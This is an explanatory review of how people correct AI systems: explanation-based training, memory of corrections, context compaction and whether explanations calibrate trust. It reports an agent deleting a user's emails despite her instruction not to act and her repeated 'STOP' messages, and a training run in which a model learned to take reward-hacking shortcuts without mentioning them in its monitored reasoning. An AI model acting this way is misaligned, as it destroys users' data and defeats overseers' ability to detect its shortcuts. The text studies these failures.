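The correction clearly helped when the backgrounds were changed, but lowered the score on the original images. A teacher who judged the network only by an ordinary held-out test would have rejected the correction. Another network, trained on photographs of animals and buses, had learned to recognise horses by a source tag in the corner. After correction it no longer focused on the tag, but its accuracy also fell, from 78% to 73%.

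The corrected leaf network still lost 8 to 13 percentage points when the background changed. It may still have used the agar in a way the maps didn't show. Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to one of the network's later layers, where the values for one part of the image can contain information from the surrounding area. The artificial backgrounds may also have confused the network because it had never seen anything like them. The researchers had no images of leaves without the misleading agar, so they could not determine the cause.

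They were less successful with ordinary colour images, where they tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 but could not stop the network from using the background. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that the colour images did not contain, so the colour network probably had too little information besides the background. A comment filter could have the same problem if it were too simple to recognise a threat without the word "Texas".

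Non-experts would probably find it harder to correct a comment filter this way than a physiologist did to correct the leaf network. The instruction "ignore the background" applies to every leaf, and software can locate the background. Schramowski and colleagues found right and wrong reasons harder to define for text. A threat can depend on a combination of individually harmless words, and the teacher may not be able to say which of them should count.

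### When only the explanation changes

Ross and colleagues state that correcting an explanation should correct the model if the explanation faithfully describes how the model works. EluciDebug meets this condition because its explanations show the classifier's own numbers. CAIPI's explanations, by contrast, come from a separate method called LIME, which randomly alters parts of a case, measures how the answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula only approximates the model, and LIME can give different explanations for the same answer on different runs.

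LIME's approximation of a model can miss the features the model relies on most. Ross and colleagues trained a network on combined measurements of iris flowers and breast tumours. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test cases, so it must have depended on them. Yet LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data. A teacher checking for misuse of the flower measurements would have seen nothing to correct. Ross and colleagues think this may have been an unusually hard case for LIME, which works best when it can hide a few meaningful chunks of the input, such as words.

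The derivatives in the penalty come directly from the network, but they measure only the effect of a very small change in the input. Suppose "Texas" is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. The network's answer could be flat around both values and jump somewhere between them. The penalty would then be close to zero, even though deleting the word would reverse the decision. CAIPI's copies would expose this mistake because they replace the word.

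Large language models can write out their reasons, which are much easier to read than a map or a list of weights. But correcting those reasons in training can lead a model to leave out more of what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. The share of them that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

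*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. Taken at face value, these figures mean that for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and that the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to about 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have indicated a great improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts.

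This small run did not produce any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional shortcuts, since a model may find more of them anyway as training rewards high scores.

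Google's accidental penalty applies to the reasons a model writes out, while the one that Ross and colleagues designed applies to reasons measured by a classifier's derivatives. Derivatives describe how the classifier's answers depend on its input, so training can reduce them only by changing that dependence, at least for small input changes around the training examples. A model produces written reasoning in addition to its answer. The reasoning can influence the answer, but training can also change the text without changing the answer.

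Suppose a model earns 1 point for a program that passes its tests but loses half a point if it mentions taking a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time and a shortcut always passes. An honest attempt then earns 0.6 points on average, which is more than the 0.5 for a shortcut the model mentions but less than the full point for one it doesn't mention. Training can reinforce unmentioned shortcuts only if they sometimes occur, and in Google's run the model already left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned at the start.

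Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. If the company penalised only the shortcuts it detected in the solutions, the model could still learn to hide them better, but its reasoning would be more likely to reveal them.

The owner of a comment filter that runs on a language model could run into a similar problem even if the model isn't trained on corrections. The filter might remove a comment and give "mentions Texas" as the reason, and the owner might reply that Texas has nothing to do with it. Even if the software saves that reply as text and the filter's explanations never mention Texas again, it may keep removing the same comments. The owner could check whether the word still affects the decision by resubmitting one of those comments with "Ohio" in place of "Texas".

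## How language models store and apply corrections

Suppose a comment filter that runs on a language model removes "Calling her a clown says more about you", and its owner replies, "He was sticking up for me! Leave those up." The reply doesn't change the model, so it can affect next month's comments only if the software identifies it as a correction, saves it in a usable form, determines which comments it covers, retrieves it when such a comment arrives and adds it to the model's input. The model then has to follow it. A correction can fail at any of these steps, and the owner may not notice until the filter repeats its mistake.

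### TeachMe and the copper penny

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, TeachMe, which answers questions and shows its reasons. In one example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny consists of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe still answers yes, now reasoning that magnets attract copper. When the user marks that as false, TeachMe changes its answer to no. It saves both corrections and later uses one of them, "A magnet cannot attract copper", to answer a question about a copper pan correctly.

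TeachMe uses a language model to write short proofs for each possible answer, each consisting of a few premises from which the answer would follow. It uses the same model to check whether each premise is true, discards any proof that fails, and gives the answer with the highest-scoring proof. To apply past corrections, it retrieves up to five saved sentences that share words with the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes one proof starting from each of these sentences, plus one without that restriction. TeachMe therefore always tries the corrections it finds, but it may still choose a proof that doesn't use them.

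After real users taught TeachMe on a small set of questions, its performance on hidden test questions improved by over 15%. With a simulated user, who supplied the key fact whenever an answer was wrong, feedback on a quarter of the training questions brought the score within 1% of what feedback on all of them achieved. But the hidden questions covered the same topics as the training questions. One of the two question sets had a version without this overlap, and the researchers split it again so that topics would overlap. That was reasonable, since a fact about copper can't help with a question about photosynthesis, but it means the gain applies to new questions on topics covered in training.

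Facts about copper are also unusually easy to store because they hold for every user, in every conversation, and from year to year. An instruction such as "Leave those up" is harder to store because how it applies depends on who said it, what "those" refers to and whether the owner still feels the same way.

### Noticing the correction and writing it down

Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as search or email. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) tests whether agents learn from corrections. Its benchmark, DC-Bench, has 71 scenarios from financial analysis and customer support. An agent works on a task about one company, Acme, and receives corrections. A memory system processes the record of that session, and a new agent then handles a request about another company, Beta. Another model grades the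 result against a list of three to eight requirements and gives no credit for recalling the correction without applying it.

| What the fresh agent received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Output of two memory systems built for facts | 12% and 15% |
| Output of two memory systems built for procedures | 34% and 49% |
| Passages of the old session, found by search | 55% |
| Passages with notes about what the user had corrected | 63% |
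| Linked records of each step in the old session | 70% |
| Linked records, plus commands based on the agent's own tool errors | 82% |
| All corrections rewritten as commands and supplied at the point of decision | 95% |

People sometimes phrase corrections as passing remarks. Vahdat and Vaezipoor give the example of a user who says "Oh, and include the USD symbol". Their software looks for keywords such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and uses a language model to judge messages it can't classify by keyword. The filter owner's reply contains none of those keywords.

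Some feedback contains no words, as when the owner restores a comment without explanation. DC-Bench includes ten scenarios where the agent must learn from its own failed or repeated tool calls, without anyone stating the lesson. The systems that saved only what had happened in the session scored 20% or less on these scenarios. The score rose to 78% when a language model examined the tool calls and wrote commands based on them. This method worked better when the model was given only the tool calls, because it wrote rules about everything when given the whole session.

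The saved text also has to make sense on its own. A system that cuts old conversations into passages may separate "Leave those up" from the comment it refers to. The best system in DC-Bench collects successive corrections of the same behaviour, keeps the final version and rewrites it as a command. For the filter, the command might be "Keep comments that repeat an insult in order to defend its target."

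An intermediate version gave agents human corrections in their original wording, along with commands derived from tool errors. The agents reliably followed the commands but often ignored the corrections. This supports rewriting corrections as commands, but the last step, from 82% to 95%, changed several other things at once, so nobody can say how much rewriting contributed. The same two researchers built the benchmark, wrote the corrections and designed the winning system, an advantage an outside team would not have had.

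The low scores of the memory systems built for facts should also be interpreted cautiously. One supplied an average of 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) per request and the other only four, so agents often had almost nothing to follow. Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that different settings might improve these results. A system that stores "the user discussed revenue with Acme" may be doing its job well, even though that memory contains no guidance on how an agent should treat Beta.

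### When the teacher changes their mind

A correction can also go out of date. If the owner of the filter decides in March to allow mild insults and changes their mind in May, a store that only adds new entries will contain both instructions. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated conversations lasting up to three months, in which users repeatedly updated or withdrew what they had said. The paper examined 25 wrong recommendations from the best memory system for that task and traced 16 to preferences the system should have discarded. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system still recommended a historical biography.

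Ordinary tests can miss this because they check only whether an answer contains the right information. Uddin and colleagues subtract a penalty for outdated information:

score = max(0, *M* − λ(1 − *F*)).

Here *M* is the share of the required current items that the answer includes, *F* is the share of the outdated items that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all items checked that are outdated. Suppose a user has three current preferences and two old ones, and an answer reflects all three current ones and one old one. An ordinary test would give it full marks, but this formula gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. On a 300-point scale covering three kinds of task, the average penalty for memory systems grew from 18.2 after a week of conversations to 29.5 after three months. A filter that keeps every correction could similarly become less reliable the longer its owner teaches it.

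### How far a correction should reach

The scope of a correction is the set of future cases to which it should apply. "Leave those up" might cover comments by that one person, comments that defend the owner, comments that quote an insult to object to it, or everything containing "clown". If the software applies the correction too narrowly, the owner will have to repeat it. If the software applies it too broadly, the filter will let abuse through, and the owner may not connect this with a correction they made weeks ago.

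Getting a model to follow a correction can conflict with limiting where the model applies it. *RLVF* (2024) compares methods for learning from verbal feedback and finds that those that successfully taught models the feedback also led them to apply it to requests where it didn't belong. Two modifications meant to prevent this reduced the problem, but the models then followed the feedback less where it did belong. The paper's own method, C3PO, reduced the misapplication while mostly preserving the intended behaviour.

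One DC-Bench scenario measures the harm done by a rule applied where it doesn't belong. An agent with no memory handled it perfectly. With each of the four earlier versions of Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system, the agent scored 40% or less, and with three of them it scored zero. Only the final version avoided the harm. All of these versions would have scored better than no memory on a test limited to cases where a correction should apply.

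The scope of a correction is even harder to determine when the teacher edits the output without saying why. Someone who shortens a draft email might want all emails to be short, or only those to close colleagues, or might have had little to say that day. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents PRELUDE, a framework for learning from such edits, and CIPHER, an algorithm that implements it. CIPHER infers a preference that would explain the edit and associates it with the context of the edit. For a new request, it retrieves preferences from similar contexts and combines them. How CIPHER measures similarity therefore determines where each preference applies, and the user never sees or approves that choice.

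CIPHER outperformed the alternatives on two tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user in both. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's kitchen tasks, which involved real people, CIPHER did worse than methods that asked questions. Software that asks questions can also ask how widely a correction applies, instead of guessing from an edit.

A correction may also apply only to certain people or for a certain time. If two moderators share a filter and disagree about sarcasm, Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system applies each moderator's own rule to that moderator's requests. For anyone else, it applies the rule supported by more corrections, or neither rule if they are tied. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) distinguish a stored item's scope from its authority to influence an action. For example, a note that someone usually deletes newsletters may be accurate and relevant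 to the current inbox without giving an agent permission to delete one. They find that research has focused more on storing and retrieving such notes than on governing or removing them.

### Finding the correction at the right moment

An owner with a dozen rules can include all of them every time the filter runs. With hundreds, the software has to select. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's systems rank the stored items once by similarity of meaning to the request and once by shared words, then combine the two rankings:

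score = 1/(60 + rank by meaning) + 1/(60 + rank by words).

An item ranked tenth by both meaning and words scores 0.029, while one ranked first by meaning but two-hundredth by words scores 0.020. The formula favours items that rank fairly high in both, which suits rules about the subject of the request but not a rule such as "include USD next to amounts", which resembles a question about Beta in neither wording nor meaning. A rule to keep everything the owner's sister writes also has nothing in common with the text of her next comment.

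The best system in DC-Bench therefore labels formatting rules when it stores them and supplies them at the start of every task. For each conditional rule, it identifies the point in the earlier session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake, and supplies the rule when a new task reaches a similar point. For example, a rule about enterprise customers becomes relevant only after the agent has looked up a customer and found that it is an enterprise customer, so a single search at the start of the task would miss the rule.

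Selecting rules this way added an average of 159 tokens to each request, compared with 1,705 for plain search. Including a sentence that explained the reason for each rule made no difference or slightly lowered compliance, because the model sometimes considered the reason and overrode the rule. DC-Bench can't show whether overriding rules is bad in general, since its corrections are ones the researchers wanted the agent to follow. A teacher who had given a careless instruction might prefer a model that considered the reason.

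An agent can fail to apply a correction even when it doesn't have to retrieve it. In 54 scenarios, the researchers left the earlier session in the agent's view, so nothing had to be saved or found. The agent complied 69% of the time, and 90% when it also received the rewritten commands. Much of this difference may come from the scenarios about tool errors, where the agent scored 0% with the session alone and above 80% with the commands. If all ten of those scenarios were among the 54, they would account for about 15 of the 21 percentage points. The commands would then have added relatively little where a person had stated the correction in the same session.

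### Having the right value and not using it

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured how often agents act on information that the memory system has correctly found. In one kind of task, a customer and an agent agree on a refund and revise the amount in a later session, and then the customer asks for the payment in another. The researchers made sure the agent could find the amount only in its memory. They counted a task as done only if the agent took the right action, not if it just mentioned the right figure.

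With GPT-4.1-mini and a memory that searched past sessions by meaning, the agent received the latest value in 55 cases and used it in 30, a failure rate of 45%. With a simpler memory that matched keywords, the agent failed to use the value 53% of the time. Both rates are upper bounds, because the automatic count missed some cases where the agent did use the value. A person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the count on seven, and in all seven the agent had used the value, typically in a different format.

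The records suggest this happened because the memory supplied the old amount alongside the new one without showing which was newer. The agent sometimes chose the old one, averaged the two or asked. Memories that overwrite old values avoid this problem. Across three models and three kinds of work, agents completed 70% to 100% of the tasks that involved updated values when the software kept a list of current facts, and 80% to 100% when it rewrote a summary after each session. With search by meaning, they completed 30% to 95%. Combining the fact list with search was worse than using the list alone, because the search brought back the old values.

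A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, showed a milder version of the same pattern on the refund and address tasks, completing 75% with search and 100% with either alternative. Claude Opus 4.8 also completed only 75% of these tasks, even with a complete transcript of the earlier sessions, but it failed for a different reason. It quoted the revised refund but declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier confirmation of what the customer had said. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct. A teacher whose correction meets this response needs to show that they had the right to make it, not explain it more clearly.

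### Following a memory that is wrong for the task

Agents can also follow advice from their memory too readily. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave agents web-browsing tasks together with advice that looked plausible but was wrong for the task. Five models followed the advice at the first step 63% to 72% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on those tasks was 49% without the advice and 23.5% with it, while the much weaker Gemma-4-E4B's fell only from 23.4% to 21.3%. More capable models followed the advice about as often as the others, but their success rates fell further because they were higher without it.

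The researchers chose these 77 tasks because memory had affected the outcome for at least one of two models. That selection could exaggerate the measured damage, so they built 231 more tasks without selecting them by outcome. On the new tasks, wrong advice lowered success by 9.5 to 26 percentage points across four models, and correct advice raised it by 25.5 to 30.7 points. On the original tasks, when wrong advice led two Qwen models away from their usual course, they returned to it only 7% to 15% of the time.

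The advice in these experiments took the form of commands about what to do and what not to do. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that commands made agents follow good corrections. The same wording may make a misplaced correction harder to resist, though neither study compared the two directly. Vahdat and Vaezipoor also consider where a rule appears in the prompt an important design choice, but when Chen and colleagues moved the wrong advice from the opening instructions to the bottom of each web page, the damage changed by no more than half a percentage point.

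Telling the agent to verify its memory before acting reduced both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit of correct advice. For Qwen3.5-27B, the harm fell from about 21 percentage points to 4, and the benefit fell from about 31 points to 20. The agent had become less compliant in general, not better at distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice. Letting the agent attempt each task without memory, and supplying the correct advice only if it failed, worked at least as well as always supplying it. But this requires a clear sign of failure and a second chance. A comment filter gets no such sign when it removes a welcome comment that its owner never sees, and an agent that deletes an email may not get a second chance.

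### An instruction lost from a full inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she says she told it "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting emails anyway. A screenshot shows the agent carrying on as she sent messages including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

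Reports differ on how many of her emails the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that it deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

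Yue says the agent lost her instruction during compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task is about to fill the window, the software has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks, but she says only the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, so the trial could not have exposed the problem.

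Yue's account is plausible but may be incomplete. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed some. Compaction of her first message also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in 100 sessions with another model, gpt-oss-120b. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but when the user afterwards sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction had been lost (37%). When the user restated the instruction straight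 after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session described in the paper, the summary had turned the task into deleting promotional emails and spam, which may help to explain why a reminder was not always enough.

In a broader test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Firmer wording helped somewhat; with one model and summary prompt, calling the instruction an important constraint raised retention from 24% to 38%. Shorter conversations helped more, with retention reaching roughly 90% in one set a tenth as long. However, most of the models that wrote the summaries were small or open-weight, and many of the long conversations were shorter ones on similar topics joined together.

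*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses in 44 real coding sessions. Of 269 requirements users had given, the next summary kept 81%. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature by rereading its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may appear only in the conversation.

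Losses can accumulate because each summary builds on the one before. Salle and colleagues also gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped 0.9 rules on average, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth about 2.7, even though the agents were explicitly prompted to include constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7 rules per summary, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet for the two models with the largest context windows, compacting more often made no measurable difference to task scores. A teacher who judged such an agent by the quality of its work would have no reason to suspect that it had lost the rules.

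The comment filter from the earlier experiments avoids this problem because it resends the owner's instructions to the model with every ten comments. An assistant that read comments, replied to them and discussed them with the owner in one conversation would be at risk. A separate list of instructions offers good protection. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small language model read each of the user's messages, copy out any lasting instruction and attach the list to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions, and in multiple-choice tests the model that received it chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% without it. The owner could also read the list and remove instructions that no longer applied.

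OpenClaw did something similar after the damage was done. According to Windows Central, it apologised to Yue and reported that it had written her instruction into its memory as a hard rule. Compaction can't remove a rule saved outside the conversation, but the software still has to give the model the rule, and the model still has to follow it. Ding and colleagues point out that nothing in a language-model agent prevents an expired permission from authorising an action. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting email, the software could block the command until the user approved it, whatever the model remembered.

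## What explanations do to the teacher's judgement

The owner of a comment filter can see its decisions and, in many systems, a stated reason for each one, but not how it works inside or whether it still has a correction they made last month. If the filter removes a threat and gives "mentions Texas" as the reason, the owner knows something is wrong. If it gives "threat", they may conclude that it has learned what they taught it.

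That works only if bad decisions tend to come with bad reasons. If a filter can produce a sensible reason for any decision, it will look well taught even when it isn't.

### When a convincing reason is evidence

Suppose the owner expects four out of five removals to be right, and a convincing reason accompanies 90% of the right removals but only 30% of the wrong ones. Seeing a convincing reason then triples the odds that a removal was right, from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of 92%. An unconvincing reason accompanies 10% of the right removals and 70% of the wrong ones, so seeing one divides the odds by seven and lowers the probability to 36%. The owner would therefore know which removals to look at again.

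If convincing reasons were equally common for right and wrong removals, the probability would stay at 80% whatever the owner read. An owner who became more confident anyway would have been persuaded without being informed. To detect this, an experiment has to include wrong decisions and test whether explanations raise acceptance of them as much as they raise acceptance of right ones.

### Explanations during teaching

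Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, had 36 crowdworkers teach a model to predict from census details, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $80,000. After every label, the model retrained and selected the person whose income it could predict with the least certainty as the next one to label. Twelve participants only gave labels. Another twelve saw the model's prediction and confirmed or rejected it. The last twelve also saw a bar chart of the five features that most influenced the prediction, with an extra bar for the model's starting assumption that most people earn less than $80,000.

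Each participant taught two models, in random order, by answering 20 questions from each. The weak model started with two labelled examples and was about 65% accurate by the end of the session. The strong one had already learned from 200 more and was about 80% accurate. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would trust each model to do the job. Those with explanations gave the weak model 2.42 and the strong one 2.99, while those who only gave labels rated them 3.14 and 3.00. The difference between these two patterns was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03).

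Explanations helped people tell the models apart by lowering their trust in the weak model. Both groups rated the strong model practically the same. This still helps a teacher decide when to stop teaching, since the main danger is stopping too early.

Without explanations, participants had little evidence for judging the model. When a model always selects its least certain cases for people to label, those cases get harder as it improves. Participants' labels matched the census 62% to 67% of the time with the weak model and only 54% to 59% with the strong one. A teacher who judged the model by how the teaching was going could easily have thought it was getting worse.

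People who knew little about incomes, as measured by their score on 20 practice cases, accepted more of the model's wrong predictions when they saw the chart than when they saw the prediction alone, while people who knew more accepted fewer (*p* = 0.05). The chart was faithful, since this kind of model makes its prediction by adding up the numbers shown in the chart. But someone who doesn't know what a craft repairer earns can't tell that the model has given the job too much weight.

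Both results come from groups of twelve, so only about six people who received explanations would have had below-average knowledge. Ghai and colleagues also tested whether three personal characteristics changed the effects of explanations on several outcomes, starting with all the interactions and dropping those that weren't significant. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05. The result about trust is the more credible of the two because the researchers had predicted that knowledge would matter, although they expected explanations to help people with little knowledge and found the opposite.

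Some participants misread the chart. One objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000" when the model had predicted less, apparently overlooking the bar for the starting assumption. EluciDebug's users had similar trouble understanding that folder size affected the system's decisions. Both times, people noticed the features of the example in front of them but neglected how common each class was.

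The owner of a comment filter is usually better placed than these participants to judge an explanation, because the owner knows best what they want removed. But an owner who hasn't yet decided what they think about mild insults may have trouble rejecting a plausible reason for removing one.

### Confidence without better predictions

EluciDebug's users did learn to predict their classifier better, and its explanations consisted of the numbers the classifier actually used. Language models, by contrast, give explanations in prose. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's answers. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked how it would answer a related question. For example, "Do some birds fly?" might follow "Do all birds fly?" The volunteers predicted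 first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. A teacher in this position would feel that their mental model had improved a lot when it had hardly changed.

The volunteers' notes suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that also answered the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, people had to guess. Some relied on a detail that turned out not to matter, such as a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs. If a filter says it removed a comment because "it insults a commenter", the owner can predict what it will do with another insult to a commenter, but not with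 an insult to a senator.

GPT-4 is now an old model. The questions were about general knowledge, so volunteers could often guess its answer from the facts alone, which left less for an explanation to add. When two language models made the same predictions in place of people, they gained much more from the explanations, especially the weaker model. So the explanations contained usable information, but the volunteers benefited little from it.

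### Arguments for wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) reports an experiment on whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. The researchers recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, because they wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

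One group of 25 saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw either R1's full written reasoning (its "reasoning trace"), a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
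|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments both for and against help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but it raised acceptance of right ones by almost 14. The full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. It helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided arguments did. People who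 saw no explanation did worst on the paper's own measure of "false trust" (last column), which Palod and colleagues attribute to that group's limited knowledge of the subjects.

Arguments for and against were the only form of explanation that clearly made people both more sceptical of wrong answers and more accepting of right ones. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a 7-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance. The larger gaps in the "difference" column could be too. The experiment gives some reason to prefer two-sided arguments, but little reason to think the other explanations were worse than no explanation.

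Its results on which explanations people found helpful are more troubling. After each problem, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though a different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so the arguments could not show how R1 reached its answer. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right about whether it was correct 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time and were right 67% of the time. A teacher's sense of having understood is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

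Half the answers in this experiment were wrong, far more than people would see from a good current model. This error rate made false trust easy to measure. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the same habits would do less damage per answer but be much harder to notice.

### Warning people about a model's limits

A system could show people beforehand where it tends to fail, instead of explaining each decision. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, registered their hypotheses in advance and tested this with 418 people in Britain, using a model that predicts from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is melanoma. Each participant looked at 15 cases, with the model's score for melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the prediction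 and how accurate they thought it was.

Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples. The next three saw, respectively, two high-confidence predictions, two low-confidence predictions, and one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's output.

A check of what participants remembered from the introduction confirmed that they had taken in the warning, but it had little effect on their trust. It did not reliably change their scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the system. For the ratings of individual cases, the researchers measured how far people's trust was from six benchmarks, such as the model's accuracy on the cases they had seen. People who had received the warning differed significantly from those who had seen no examples on three of the six benchmarks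 for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. It made no difference whether the examples showed confident or unsure predictions.

A general warning may do so little because people can't apply it to particular cases. Someone who knows that blurring can change the result still can't tell whether it has changed this one. Similarly, the owner of a filter who reads that it "may struggle with sarcasm" can't tell whether that led it to wrongly remove a particular comment they haven't seen.

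Ventura and colleagues stress that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far trust was from the benchmarks, and the introduction for another 3%. But part of the cases' effect comes from the way this distance is measured. Someone who rated every case 70 would be perfectly calibrated on a set where the model was 70% accurate and 20 points off on a set where it was 90% accurate, even if they had paid no attention to the cases. The cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction for another 5%.

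The researchers also expected trust to become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but found no sign that it did. They could not fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time, so this is only weak evidence that calibration didn't improve. Participants also never learned which predictions were right, so they probably couldn't have learned much from experience. The owner of a comment filter gets better feedback, because they can read a comment and decide for themselves whether the filter was right about it.

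People can use evidence about performance when they have it. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, told 196 people about two programs that read handwritten digits. One scored 99% on the first of two tests and 80% on the second, which measured how well the programs handled new material. The other scored 95% and 90%. After an explanation of the difference between the tests, participants rightly trusted the second program significantly more.

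The researchers then showed 100 of these people two programs, with pictures of how certain each was about a whole set of digits and examples of digits it was sure or unsure about. They again trusted the better program more. But they were no more trusting than the other participants, who saw plain figures, and no more satisfied with what they were shown. When asked what they had relied on, 36 mentioned the number of uncertain points and 29 mentioned whether the labels on individual digits made sense. Counting uncertain points would also favour a program that was wrongly sure of itself. Looking at the digits is a better test, because anyone can see whether a program is unsure about a badly written 7 or a clear one.

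### Whether the stated reason was the real one

When a language model explains a decision it has already made, it chooses each word based on the text so far, which includes the comment and the decision but not the calculations that led to the decision. The model can therefore write a good justification for "remove" that played no part in the decision. Reasoning written before the decision can also leave things out, as it did when Google's model took shortcuts without mentioning them. Commercial systems often show users only a summary of the reasoning.

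Researchers can't directly observe the true reason for a model's decision, but they can test the stated reason by changing the input, as the owner does by swapping "Texas" for "Ohio". If the stated reason for a filter's decision is "threat", removing the threat should change the decision, and swapping the states should not. If swapping the states does reverse the decision, the explanation left out something that affected it.

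In a stricter version, the model has to propose the change itself. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests whether models can explain a yes-or-no decision by rewriting the input so that they would decide differently. The researchers give the rewritten input to the same model in a new session, so that it can't see its original decision, which could influence the result. Older methods find such changes by trial and error, for example by swapping "terrible" for "great" in a film review and checking whether the model's answer changes. A model that could accurately identify what its decisions depend on could propose a change that worked at the first attempt. The paper concludes that models' proposals are unreliable.

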